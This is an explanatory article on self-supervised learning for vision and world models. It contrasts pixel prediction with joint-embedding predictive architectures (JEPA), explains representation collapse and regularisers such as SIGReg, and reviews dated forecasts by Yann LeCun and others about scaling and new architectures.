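# Scaling versus abstract representations: what self-supervised learning researchers expect in the next few years

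## Self-supervised learning, representations and world models

Self-supervised learning trains AI systems on unlabelled data. Engineers hide part of a text, an image or a video and train a neural network to predict the hidden part from the rest. The hidden part serves as the correct answer, so the method works on almost any amount of raw data. Developers use it to train both language models and general-purpose vision systems. Some researchers expect larger versions of today's methods to produce systems that model how the world works, while others think the field needs a different training objective. The debate relies on about a dozen terms, several of which researchers use inconsistently.

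### Predicting the missing part

In the simplest case, text, a language model receives the words "she put the kettle on to make some" and returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The next word in the original sentence was "tea". The loss, which training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "tea", so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The training software adjusts the model's parameters (the tunable numbers inside the network) to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words.

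For video, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, cut each clip into small blocks, two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across, hide some of the blocks and train a network to fill the gaps. If the missing blocks show a rolling ball, a network can fill them well only by projecting the ball's motion forward. Much of the dispute is about whether the network should reconstruct the missing pixels, as in VideoMAE, or predict a numerical description of the missing blocks, as in V-JEPA. *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) sets out this contrast.

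Text is easier to model than images because words are discrete and images are continuous, as *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) points out. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the consequence, which is that a model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody can list every possible next video frame. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs the company AMI Labs, calls a probability distribution over all those frames mathematically intractable. Video generators avoid this problem by producing samples of plausible footage without computing the distribution explicitly. One dispute between the two camps is whether that is enough for a system that has to understand what it films.

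### Encoders and representations

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation or embedding. An abstract representation keeps what helps prediction or action, such as the path of a moving object, and drops detail that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every blade of grass behind it. Such a representation can still be larger than the input. In the robot experiments of Assran and colleagues, the encoder turns a video frame of 256 by 256 pixels, which holds about 197,000 colour values, into a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 1,408 numbers at each, or about 360,000 numbers in all.

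### Three families of training objective

Vision researchers train encoders with three main kinds of objective, roughly the division used in *From Alignment to Prediction* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026). In the losses below, E is the encoder, x is an image or clip, x̃ is x with parts masked, and the double bars denote the size of a difference.

| Family | Target | Loss in its simplest form | Examples |
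|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel prediction | the raw image or video | ‖D(E(x̃)) − x‖² | MAE, VideoMAE, Pixio |
| View matching | the representation of another view of the same image | ‖E(x₁) − E(x₂)‖² | SimCLR, DINO |
| Latent prediction | the representation of the missing part | ‖P(E(x̃)) − Ē(x)‖² | I-JEPA, V-JEPA |

Pixel prediction needs a decoder that turns the representation back into an image. Researchers still use this method. For example, *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) describes Pixio, a pixel-prediction model trained on two billion images from the web.

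In view matching, x₁ and x₂ are two crops or recolourings of one picture, and the encoder should give both nearly the same representation. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR also push the representations of different pictures apart. Self-distillation methods such as DINO instead train the network to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself.

Latent prediction adds a predictor, P, which estimates the representation of the masked part from the visible part. The target comes from Ē, which in the V-JEPA models is again a slowly updated copy of the encoder. LeCun calls this family the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

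View matching and latent prediction overlap. Self-distillation models such as iBOT and DINOv2 combine view matching with latent prediction of masked patches, as *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) notes. Siméoni and colleagues place DINOv3 in a line of work separate from JEPA. But LeCun's lecture slides, *World Models* (2026), list DINO alongside I-JEPA and V-JEPA as a way of training a JEPA, and Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, treat view matching as a JEPA whose predictor leaves its input unchanged. A success for DINOv3 therefore counts as a success for JEPA only under LeCun's broad usage. The narrow usage is safer because it ties the name to a specific objective.

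Matching or predicting representations carries a risk that predicting pixels does not. If the encoder returns all zeros for every image, view matching succeeds because the two views agree perfectly, and latent prediction succeeds because the predictor only has to return zeros too. The loss is zero in both cases, but the encoder's output is useless. Researchers call this failure collapse, and *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) also uses the term for a milder form, in which representations still vary but only along a few directions. Pixel prediction avoids complete collapse because a decoder that receives identical numbers for a cat and a bus cannot reconstruct both.

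Like view matching, latent prediction can collapse, because its targets also come from an encoder and stop varying once that encoder collapses. Dutta and colleagues argue that it avoids collapse because a constant representation could not predict varied targets, but this wrongly assumes that the targets keep varying. Both methods need a safeguard, such as a comparison with other images or an extra term in the loss. Terver and colleagues call preventing collapse the key challenge in training JEPAs.

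### World models and policies

A world model predicts what will happen if an agent acts. This can be written as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ is the current state, aₜ is the action and sₜ₊₁ is the next state. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) separates the state from the observation. A camera frame is an observation, while the state should also cover what the frame leaves out, such as a ball that has just rolled behind a sofa, so a model has to construct the state from earlier frames. Because the future is uncertain, *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version as a probability distribution over several future states, given the current state and a sequence of actions.

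Self-supervised pretraining alone does not produce such a model. After pretraining, V-JEPA 2 can predict missing parts of a video, but it has no input for actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze its encoder and trained a second predictor on under 62 hours of robot video and records of how the robot's hand moved. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, is a world model in the sense just defined, and a planner can use it.

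1. The robot receives a photograph of the goal. The encoder turns this photograph and the current camera frame into representations.
2. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences. Each action is seven numbers, for the change in the hand's position, its orientation and its grip.
3. For every sequence, the world model computes the representation that should result at the end, and the planner measures how far this lies from the representation of the goal.
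4. The planner draws new sequences near the best ones and repeats the comparison several times.
5. The robot carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, takes a new frame and plans again.

A policy maps the current observation, and sometimes a verbal instruction, directly to an action without simulating the outcome. Robotics researchers usually build one through imitation, by training a network on recorded demonstrations to produce the actions an expert would take.

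A planner can adapt to a new goal by changing one term in the quantity it minimises, whereas a policy responds well only if its training prepared it for that kind of goal. LeCun stresses this difference, and in his slides he describes agents built on language models as policies that cannot imagine the effects of their actions. However, a policy needs only one pass through a network, while a planner must run a simulation for every candidate, and a policy avoids the errors that a faulty simulation would cause. Engineers can also combine the two approaches. In Dyna, a 1991 scheme that *Physical AI* (2026) describes, a learned model supplies extra experience from which the agent learns how to act. An agent can therefore benefit greatly from a world model during training and still run as a policy afterwards.

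### What researchers call a world model

"World model" has other definitions besides the one above, and the survey *World Models* (2026) finds none that is universally accepted. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from reward, the term refers fairly precisely to a learned model of how states change, coupled with a predictor of reward. But people also apply it to video generators that do not model actions, to whatever language models may encode internally about the world, and to specialised simulators in medicine and climate science. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* adds models of a scene in three dimensions plus time, and quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Angjoo Kanazawa's view that a language model "already has a very good world model".

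Researchers disagree about whether video generators count as world models. A system that continues a clip plausibly, with no way to specify an action, does not predict the consequences of actions. GameNGen does, because according to *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) it predicts the next frame of a video game from past frames and the player's actions. Hou and colleagues would count such a system as a world model whose states are images, provided that its predictions respond to actions in a way that helps decisions. LeCun would not, because he requires world models to predict in an abstract representation space, and his slides list video generation systems among the things world models should not be.

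His requirement may turn out to be good engineering advice, but using it as a definition settles the dispute by excluding every pixel-predicting system. Here, a world model is any model that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action, whether the state consists of pixels or abstract numbers. The claim that a language model contains a world model is about its internal representations and requires different evidence.

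### Testing encoders and scaling them

To find out what an encoder has learned, researchers usually freeze its parameters and train only a small readout network that turns its representations into answers. Because the encoder cannot adapt to the task, the readout's score reflects what the encoder learned in pretraining. Assran and colleagues use this method on six classification tasks, some of which depend mostly on motion and others on appearance.

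Scores from two frozen evaluations are comparable only if the readouts match, because a readout with several layers can extract information that a linear one would miss. A high score shows that information about the present input can be extracted, but not that the model can predict what an action will do.

Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, its training data or its compute (the total calculation that training takes) without changing what the training method optimises. V-JEPA 2 increased the model from 300 million parameters to over a billion, the dataset from 2 million videos to 22 million, and the training run from 90,000 steps to 252,000. Compute depends on all of these and on the size of each input. Training the largest encoder on long, high-resolution clips from start to finish would have taken one graphics processor roughly 60 years. Using such clips only in the last phase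 cut that time about eightfold.

In practice, scaling can be hard to separate from new methods. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues enlarged the DINO recipe to 7 billion parameters, but long training runs degraded the model's representations of individual image patches, so they added a new training phase, called Gram anchoring, to repair them. DINOv3 can reasonably be classed as either scaling or a new method.

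### An example of abstraction

LeCun likes to explain abstraction with a gas. Take one mole of it, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, in a 25-litre cylinder at 300 kelvin, a warm room. A full description would list three numbers for the position of each molecule and three for its velocity, some 3.6 × 10²⁴ in total, and no instrument could measure them. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, needs only the amount of gas, its temperature and its volume:

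P = nRT / V = (1 × 8.314 × 300) / 0.025 ≈ 99,800 pascals,

which is close to atmospheric pressure. Now add an action. Someone pushes a piston in slowly, holding the temperature steady, until the volume has halved. The law gives about 199,500 pascals. This is a world model in miniature, with a state, an action and a next state, and it tracks no molecules at all.

The gas law works because its coarse description is self-contained. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, expresses this as a map from microscopic to macroscopic states, chosen so that the macroscopic states evolve stably by their own rules. *Physical AI* has a similar idea, a state that "preserves answers" but need not reproduce every observation. Such a description preserves only some answers. For example, the gas law can't predict where a particular molecule will be in one second.

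The law is also slightly wrong. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes the law as the result of two operations. The first, an approximation, introduces error by treating collisions between molecules as frictionless and elastic. The second, an abstraction, drops detail by replacing the molecules' kinetic energy with their temperature, a measure of its average. A learned model can do either without the other.

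Physicists worked out that temperature and volume were the right variables. An encoder has to learn the equivalents for scenes such as kitchens and traffic from data, and researchers disagree about whether it should predict pixels or representations. A network that predicts pixels must reproduce unpredictable detail, but it may still form compact internal variables because they make prediction easier. A network that predicts representations can omit that detail, but it may also omit something a planner needs. The better choice could depend on the data. For simple linear models, *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) shows mathematically that reconstructing the input is preferable when irrelevant features are weak, and that working only with representations is preferable when they are strong.

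Widely used training methods may yield systems that model how the world works at an abstract level if they are scaled up in parameters, data and compute, or this may require a different training objective, such as predicting representations instead of raw data. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that with enough video, simulation and other data, a world model will form spontaneously inside the network, while LeCun is betting on a new architecture that does not generate raw data.

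## What researchers have predicted, and how earlier predictions turned out

Few researchers put dates on their predictions about self-supervised learning. LeCun often does, so most of the dated predictions are his. His predictions about which architecture will dominate have different deadlines from his predictions about human-level intelligence.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
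|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2025 | No human-level AI within two years | January 2027 | Holding, on his definition |
| LeCun, January 2025 | A new paradigm for AI architectures emerges | January 2028 to January 2030 | Open |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Language models stop being the central component of AI systems | January 2030 | Open, with a vague criterion |
| LeCun, apparently January 2025 | Human-level AI is at least five to six years away | 2030 to 2031 | Open |
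| LeCun, late 2025 | "Baby" versions of his new architecture appear | Late 2026 | Due now, and arguable |
| Schmidhuber, February 2026 | World models benefit from scale as language models did | About 2036 | Open, with no stated measure |
| LeCun, April 2026 | At best, confidence in a good path, but no human-level AI | April 2031 | Open |

### LeCun's deadlines

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave several versions of much the same forecast in one session. According to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he first said he expected a new paradigm for AI architectures to emerge within three to five years. He later said that language models would last "probably three to five years" and that within five "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", then limited this claim to their use as the central component of an AI system.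 Later still, he dropped that qualification and said language models are "not going to be with us five years from now".

The narrow version is the fair one to hold him to, since he corrected himself almost immediately, but it's also the hardest to score. If a household robot in 2030 takes spoken orders through a language model and plans its movements with a JEPA, it's unclear which of the two is central. The sweeping version is much easier to check, because it fails if even one popular chatbot still runs on a language model in January 2030.

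The new paradigm is somewhat easier to recognise because LeCun described it. He expects systems that predict the consequences of their actions and use those predictions to plan, and that are probably not "generative in the sense that we understand it today". If a video generator learned to plan well, he would therefore be right about the abilities but wrong about the method.

LeCun also told the Davos audience that AI would not reach human level within two years, contrary to what some people were then claiming. That deadline is next month. In his September 2026 keynote at ECCV, a large computer vision conference, he granted that AI can write code and win mathematics olympiads, but pointed out that we still lack household robots and fully self-driving cars (Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, 2026, is an edited Chinese version). By that standard his forecast will almost certainly hold, though someone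 who measures intelligence by purely intellectual work could reasonably judge it differently.

His best-case date for human-level AI has moved later. At the CES trade show, apparently also in January 2025, he said that if Meta's plan succeeded and met no obstacles, "I don't see this happening for five to six years", as ETCentric's *CES* reports. That meant 2030 or 2031 at the earliest. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) quoted him as saying that, at best, people might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path, "but not yet at human intelligence", and that the problem is "almost certainly much harder than we think". That rules out human-level AI before April 2031, so his earliest date slipped by three to fifteen months in the fifteen months between the two statements.

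Five years seems to be LeCun's usual forecasting horizon. An undated item in The Decoder, from his time at Meta, is titled *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. LeCun dislikes the term.) A forecast is hard to prove wrong if its deadline moves each time it is repeated, so it makes sense to count from the first statement. The Davos deadline therefore stays at January 2030, even if LeCun says "within five years" again later.

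Some of LeCun's best-known statements have no deadline. In a December 2025 podcast, *EP20* (2025), he discusses the plan to reach superintelligence by training language models on more synthetic data, hiring thousands of people to school them and adjusting the reinforcement learning. "It's just never going to work," he says. No date will confirm this prediction, though a success could refute it in principle. In practice even that may be impossible, because a successful system would probably combine a language model with video training, search and other parts, and LeCun could credit the other parts.

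At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, LeCun repeated that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as calling them "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and readings from industrial sensors. This second claim is about the present, so researchers can test it now.

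The ECCV keynote ended with advice that vision researchers stop working on generative models, stop researching language models, and turn to joint embedding, abstract representations and world models. The advice has no deadline, but it implies a forecast about where the next advances will come from. A doctoral student who took it in September 2026 will finish around 2030 or 2031 and will know by then whether it was good.

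### AMI Labs and its first deadline

LeCun has since started a company based on his view. AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), or about $4.5 billion after it. Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office took part.

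This is a great deal of money for a company with no product, but it is weak evidence that the approach will work. An investor can sensibly back a project with a one-in-ten chance of success if the potential return is large enough. If JEPA fails, though, its defenders will no longer be able to blame a lack of serious funding outside Meta, as they could until 2026.

The company's timetable is loose. LeCun said over lunch in Paris in late 2025, shortly before he left Meta, that "baby" versions of his new architecture would appear within 12 months and larger ones within a few years, according to Heikkilä in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. He added that there might be an obstacle nobody had seen yet.

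Those 12 months are now ending, and AMI Labs appears to have released no model. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, told a conference panel that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans in public, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. It could still have a working prototype that outsiders have not seen.

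Whether the prediction has failed depends on what counts as a baby version. V-JEPA 2-AC already predicts in an abstract space and plans, but it came out in 2025, months before the lunch. If it counts, LeCun was predicting something that already existed. He also told Heikkilä that the new architecture would have "emotions", by which he meant evaluations learned from past experience, such as recoiling from someone who has pinched you before. V-JEPA 2-AC only compares predicted outcomes with its goal. If a baby version must also have learned evaluations, no public system has fulfilled the prediction.

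### Forecasts from people who expect scale to help

Researchers who are optimistic about scaling have made vaguer predictions. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM network and has worked on world models since 1990, opened a workshop on world modelling at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, in February 2026. According to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), his position is that all the conceptual pieces of a general-purpose AI built around a world model date from the last millennium, and that the remaining work is to combine them and scale up the result.

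When an audience member asked Schmidhuber where the field would be in ten years, he said that world models would benefit from the same scaling trend as language models, but that the problem was harder. Language models can train on downloaded text, whereas an agent has to produce much of its own data by trying things out. An agent with a poor model then chooses poor experiments, a difficulty that doesn't arise when training on web text.

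The question is about the years up to 2036, but Schmidhuber's answer contains no milestone. His forecast would be correct if a robot could run a kitchen by then, but also if prediction error fell steadily as models grew, which is a very low bar. The forecast conflicts with LeCun's on one point. If Schmidhuber is right, the field already has its main ideas, and a "new paradigm" in 2030 would use those same ideas with more compute.

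Another speaker at the workshop trains video generators to simulate environments where robots can practice. The speaker hoped that, with enough scale, a model's training data would cover situations it now misses, and said the team was still exploring whether scale would also stop the model from generating impossible events. The speaker gave no date for either.

In the closing panel, LeCun described a different route to the same goal. He said that leaders of the big AI companies plan to use their current systems for programming, then mathematics, then machine-learning research, in the hope that this will solve robotics and other open problems. Language models might then help invent the architecture that replaces them. That would fulfil LeCun's own Davos forecast, though both camps would claim the result.

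Forecasts of AGI are more common than forecasts about training objectives, and some are much more precise than others. LeCun told the CES audience that he agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AGI was thousands of days away. "The question is, how many thousands?" he added. Two thousand days is about five and a half years and nine thousand is almost twenty-five, so the two men could agree on the phrase and still expect AGI about nineteen years apart. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a more precise forecast in a blog post at the end of 2011. He published a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI, with its mean at 2028.

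Even a precise forecast of when AGI will arrive would do little to settle this debate. If AGI arrived in 2028, we would still need to determine whether it came from predicting tokens, pixels or representations, or from something added to those methods.

### What surveys can and can't tell us

The most cited survey in this argument comes from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for the whole field. The survey had 475 respondents, and 76% of those who answered the question on scaling thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

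The 76% did not necessarily agree with LeCun. The society's members include specialists in logic, planning, robotics and other subjects, and only some of them train encoders on unlabelled data. A respondent who thinks AI needs symbolic reasoning would give the same answer as one who thinks it needs JEPA. The question is also about AGI, so a researcher could expect scaling today's methods to produce excellent world models but still answer "unlikely" because they doubt that this amounts to AGI.

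The 475 respondents also chose to fill in the questionnaire, and nobody knows how they differ from those who didn't, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about four percentage points, doesn't apply. The survey is also more than a year and a half old, and "current approaches" meant something different in early 2025.

There appears to be no published survey of self-supervised learning researchers. The long-running questions on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus are about when AGI will arrive and don't mention the training objective. The Mila workshop, which about 158 people attended in person, would have been a good place to run a poll, though not a neutral one, since "world model" dominated a word cloud of the accepted papers' titles and "LLM" was barely visible. Even there, the speakers disagreed about whether to generate video and whether the field lacks ideas or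 only scale.

### The gelato bet

Some older predictions can now be checked, and the best documented is a bet over ice cream. In 2014 the leading object detector was R-CNN, from a group at Berkeley that included Jitendra Malik. Its network first learned to classify over a million hand-labelled images from ImageNet, then learned to find objects in a smaller dataset called PASCAL VOC. Malik's Berkeley colleague Alexei Efros suspected that the ImageNet labels were unnecessary.

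On 23 September 2014, Efros bet that by the first day of autumn 2015, some method would match or beat R-CNN at detection on PASCAL VOC without any extra human annotations for pretraining. The stake was one gelato.

Efros lost, although his own group had come closest to what he needed, with a network trained to predict the relative position of two patches of an image. It reached an average precision of about 46%, compared with about 54% for R-CNN, which was pretrained with labels. The same sort of detector reached about 40% with no pretraining, so pretraining on unlabelled images had closed less than half of the gap between no pretraining and pretraining with labels.

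The idea behind the bet came true in 2019, about four years late. In May, a DeepMind team reported that pretraining with its contrastive method came close to pretraining on ImageNet labels for PASCAL VOC object detection. In November, Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook published MoCo, another contrastive method, which scored 55.9 on a stricter average-precision measure, against 53.5 for a network of the same design pretrained with labels. In December, the DeepMind team revised its paper to report that its method now beat pretraining with labels too.

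Under the literal terms of the bet, though, the date is earlier. Efros only had to match R-CNN's 2014 score, and detectors improved so quickly that by 2017 one called DSOD had comfortably passed it without any pretraining. That result did not show that unlabelled data was useful. A bet on JEPA today would probably be better if it compared JEPA with the best rival of the same year and size rather than with a fixed score.

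### LeCun's earlier predictions

In December 2016, in a keynote at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning was the icing and reinforcement learning was the cherry. (He later replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised".) He set no date, but the comparison implied that AI systems would get most of what they know from unlabelled data. This was a bold prediction when the best vision systems depended on labels and AlphaGo had just made reinforcement learning famous.

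The prediction came true for text in 2018, when the first GPT and Google's BERT learned from large amounts of unlabelled writing and then needed comparatively few labelled examples for each task. Large language models have been trained in the same order ever since, with a round of reinforcement learning at the end. Since 2024, companies have put more and more computation into reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the predicted proportions of each kind of learning look less secure than the predicted order.

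LeCun had sought this success in pixel-level prediction, but he told the Mila workshop that he had tried for ten years to make it work and had failed. He was right about the kind of learning that would succeed but wrong about where it would succeed first. His current forecast also combines a general claim, about learning from the physical world, with a specific one, about JEPA. The general claim could come true even if the specific one does not.

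A more specific prediction went badly. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a machine trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves along with the table when somebody pushes it. He thought even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would fail, because nobody writes such things down. By the following year, chatbots were answering the question correctly. LeCun may have a point if he replies that giving the right answer in words is not the same as understanding physics.

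His June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a design for a whole system, also without deadlines. A JEPA would serve as the world model. Several stacked JEPAs would plan over different time spans, and a module called the configurator would adjust the system to the task at hand.

Part of this design now exists. Meta's researchers released I-JEPA for images in 2023 and V-JEPA for video in 2024, and by 2025, three years after the paper, V-JEPA 2 was guiding a robot arm. Because LeCun helped build these models, they are better evidence that the design can be built than that he foresaw where the field would go.

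The stacked version has not arrived in any comparable form. When V-JEPA 2's robot picks something up and puts it down elsewhere, people give it photographs of the intermediate steps, a job the higher levels were meant to do. At the Mila panel in February 2026, LeCun still described the hierarchy and the configurator as things to build. Another panellist asked where the training signal for the hierarchy would come from and suggested text, since an instruction such as "walk across the room" covers a longer stretch of time than "step forward one metre". LeCun answered that text is a crutch and that a house cat plans hierarchically without it.

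## The case for predicting in an abstract space

Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero, a computer scientist at Brown University, want AI systems to predict the world without having to reconstruct every pixel. When a camera films a car driving past a row of trees, a loss computed on pixels penalizes errors on the leaves just as it does errors on the car, while a loss computed on representations lets the encoder omit the leaves.

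LeCun gives four arguments for predicting in an abstract space, about unpredictable detail, the amount of data in vision, how quickly teenagers learn to drive, and how compact a world model is. Only the first is an argument against predicting pixels. The other three support learning from video or planning with a world model, and a good video generator might do both.

### How a JEPA learns

I-JEPA, which learns from still images, is the simplest example. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) sets out its equations and applies its masking scheme to 224-by-224-pixel photographs, each cut into 196 patches. One training step runs as follows.

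1. The software picks four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20% of the image, and one context block covering at least 85%. It removes from the context whatever overlaps a target.
2. The context encoder turns the remaining patches into representations, s_x.
3. The target encoder processes the image, and the software keeps its representations of the patches in the target blocks, s_y.
4. The predictor, g, receives s_x and a marker, z, for the position of each missing patch. It outputs an estimate of s_y.
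5. The loss is the squared distance between estimate and target, ‖g(s_x, z) − s_y‖². The software adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce it, and leaves the target encoder alone.
6. The target encoder then moves slightly towards the context encoder. Each of its parameters becomes 99.6% of its old value plus 0.4% of the context encoder's value.

At each step, the target encoder's new weights are 99.6% its old weights and 0.4% the context encoder's, so they are roughly an average of the context encoder's weights over the last 250 steps. The 99.6% rises to 100% by the end of training, so the target encoder gradually stops changing. The model doesn't produce an image at any step. Giving the predictor actions as input, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, makes it a world model.

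### Two ways to prevent collapse

An encoder that can ignore irrelevant detail, such as moving leaves, can also ignore things that matter, such as a car. In the extreme case, called collapse, it ignores its input entirely. In his slides *World Models*, LeCun divides the safeguards against collapse into distillation, which relies on the slowly averaged target encoder, and information maximisation, which adds a term to the loss to keep representations varied.

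The averaged encoder helps because the loss never pushes it directly towards a constant output. Its parameters start out random, so it gives different outputs for different images, and the context encoder has to track those differences. A constant output would still bring the loss to zero, so the method works only if training avoids that solution. *Drive vs. Decay* analyses the start of training as a balance between a force that makes representations grow and a decay that shrinks them to nothing. The share of the input hidden, the scale of the predictor and the speed of the averaging all shift this balance. Experiments with more than 800 training configurations on tabular data confirmed the predicted boundary between growth and collapse.

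*Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that even successful runs can begin with a collapse, in which the prediction loss falls quickly but the representations remain useless for other tasks. The averaging caused this by keeping the target encoder so close to the context encoder that prediction became trivial. The collapse lasted thousands of steps on both images and sensor readings, and ended once the context encoder's updates outpaced the averaging. The paper treats collapse as a temporary phase of training rather than a flaw in the objective.

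That may be too reassuring. *Clin-JEPA* (2026), which trains on patient records, reports collapses that began within 800 to 2,250 steps and calls them irreversible. But its evidence is also thin, because the researchers stopped those runs early, perhaps before any recovery could have begun. In one run, the representations had mostly shrunk in scale without losing their variety. An engineer who sees an early collapse still can't be sure whether to wait or restart.

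The averaged encoder can also be replaced with a frozen one, as Apple researchers did in *Rethinking JEPA* (2025). This removes the risk that the encoder and target will drift towards a constant together. According to a summary of the paper, they first trained the target encoder to reconstruct pixels, then froze it and trained a second network to predict its representations. This complicates LeCun's advice to abandon generative models, because the targets for latent prediction here come from a model trained to predict pixels.

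In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) drop the averaged encoder and, for images, the predictor as well, which leaves view matching plus a penalty. They argue that if nobody knows which task the representations will serve, their distribution should be an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud of points with the same spread in every direction.

A representation of just two numbers, with a linear readout fitted by least squares, shows why. The uncertainty in the readout's weights is proportional to 1/v₁ + 1/v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two numbers. If both variances are 1, this expression equals 2. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, which have the same total, it equals 10.5, so the readout needs about five times as many labelled examples to reach the same precision. For the nonlinear readouts that Balestriero and LeCun analyse, the Gaussian is the unique best shape for the distribution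 of representations.

Testing directly whether a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is Gaussian would be expensive. Their penalty, sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), tests one-dimensional projections instead. The software draws about a thousand random directions, projects the batch onto each one, and checks whether the resulting numbers follow a standard bell curve. For this it computes φ(t), the average of e^(itx) over the projected values x, at 17 values of t between −5 and 5. A bell curve gives e^(−t²/2). If every representation is zero, φ(t) is 1 everywhere, while the bell curve gives 0.135 at t = 2, so complete collapse incurs a large penalty. The full loss is

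(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × SIGReg,

and Balestriero and LeCun recommend starting with λ = 0.05. They trained about 50 network designs this way without a collapse.

Partial collapse is harder to detect. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 representations with 64 numbers each, restricted them to 48 directions, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. These batches received a lower penalty than genuine Gaussian samples. SIGReg accepted 90% of batches even when they varied in only 32 directions. Using more projections did not help, because the limit is the batch size. With 1,024 representations, SIGReg did reject the batches with 48 directions.

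Das and Chaudhari also found that the two parts of the loss conflict. The prediction term is lowest when ambiguous images have representations of small magnitude, but in an isotropic Gaussian, magnitude is independent of direction. They point out that the optimality theorem covers the worst case over all tasks, and real tasks have structure that a less uniform representation can use. Their alternative, PolarReg, lets magnitude depend on direction. On ImageNet, it matched LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs (passes through the data).

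These results undermine the claim that theory has identified the right target distribution, but they strengthen the wider case for latent prediction, because the corrected method learns faster. They also show that LeJEPA is less simple to use than its one remaining setting, λ, might suggest. Changing λ shifted accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet by up to 7.7 percentage points, so it still needs careful tuning. Zeyu Yang, a doctoral student at Rice University, similarly points out that the success of LeWorldModel, a world model trained with SIGReg, depends on tuned choices beyond the single setting in its loss.

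Researchers also disagree about whether engineers can trust the training loss. Balestriero and LeCun report a rank correlation of about 85% between LeJEPA's loss and accuracy on later tasks. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) warns that under similar regularised losses, collapsed and healthy encoders can produce nearly identical training curves. It recommends regularly checking the encoder on a held-out task, which takes little enough compute that nobody needs to rely on the loss alone.

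### Unpredictable detail

How much capacity a pixel predictor wastes on leaves depends on how it is trained. Under a squared-error loss, the best estimate of something unpredictable is its average, which is easy to learn. A network can predict a green blur for the leaves and use its remaining parameters for the car. The leaves then add error that further training can't remove, but they take up little capacity. A generator that has to draw convincing leaves wastes more capacity, since it must learn how leaves look and move. Any pixel predictor must also reproduce detail that is predictable but useless, such as the pattern on a wallpaper.

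Balestriero and LeCun studied this second problem in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024). They separated the components of small photographs that account for most of the variation in pixel values from those that account for little. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, learned the high-variance components first. The components most useful for recognising objects had low variance, and the autoencoder learned them last. This explains why reconstructions can look good long before the encoder is useful for recognition. The autoencoder did learn the useful features if training lasted long enough, so researchers who favour predicting pixels can still defend their approach.

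Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, looked for the corresponding bias in latent prediction. They found that self-distillation in deep linear networks favours "high-influence" features, which have a large regression coefficient when one view is used to predict the other. A noisy feature varies a lot but predicts little, so its coefficient is small. This provides a mechanism that supports LeCun's intuition, but only in networks far simpler than those used in practice.

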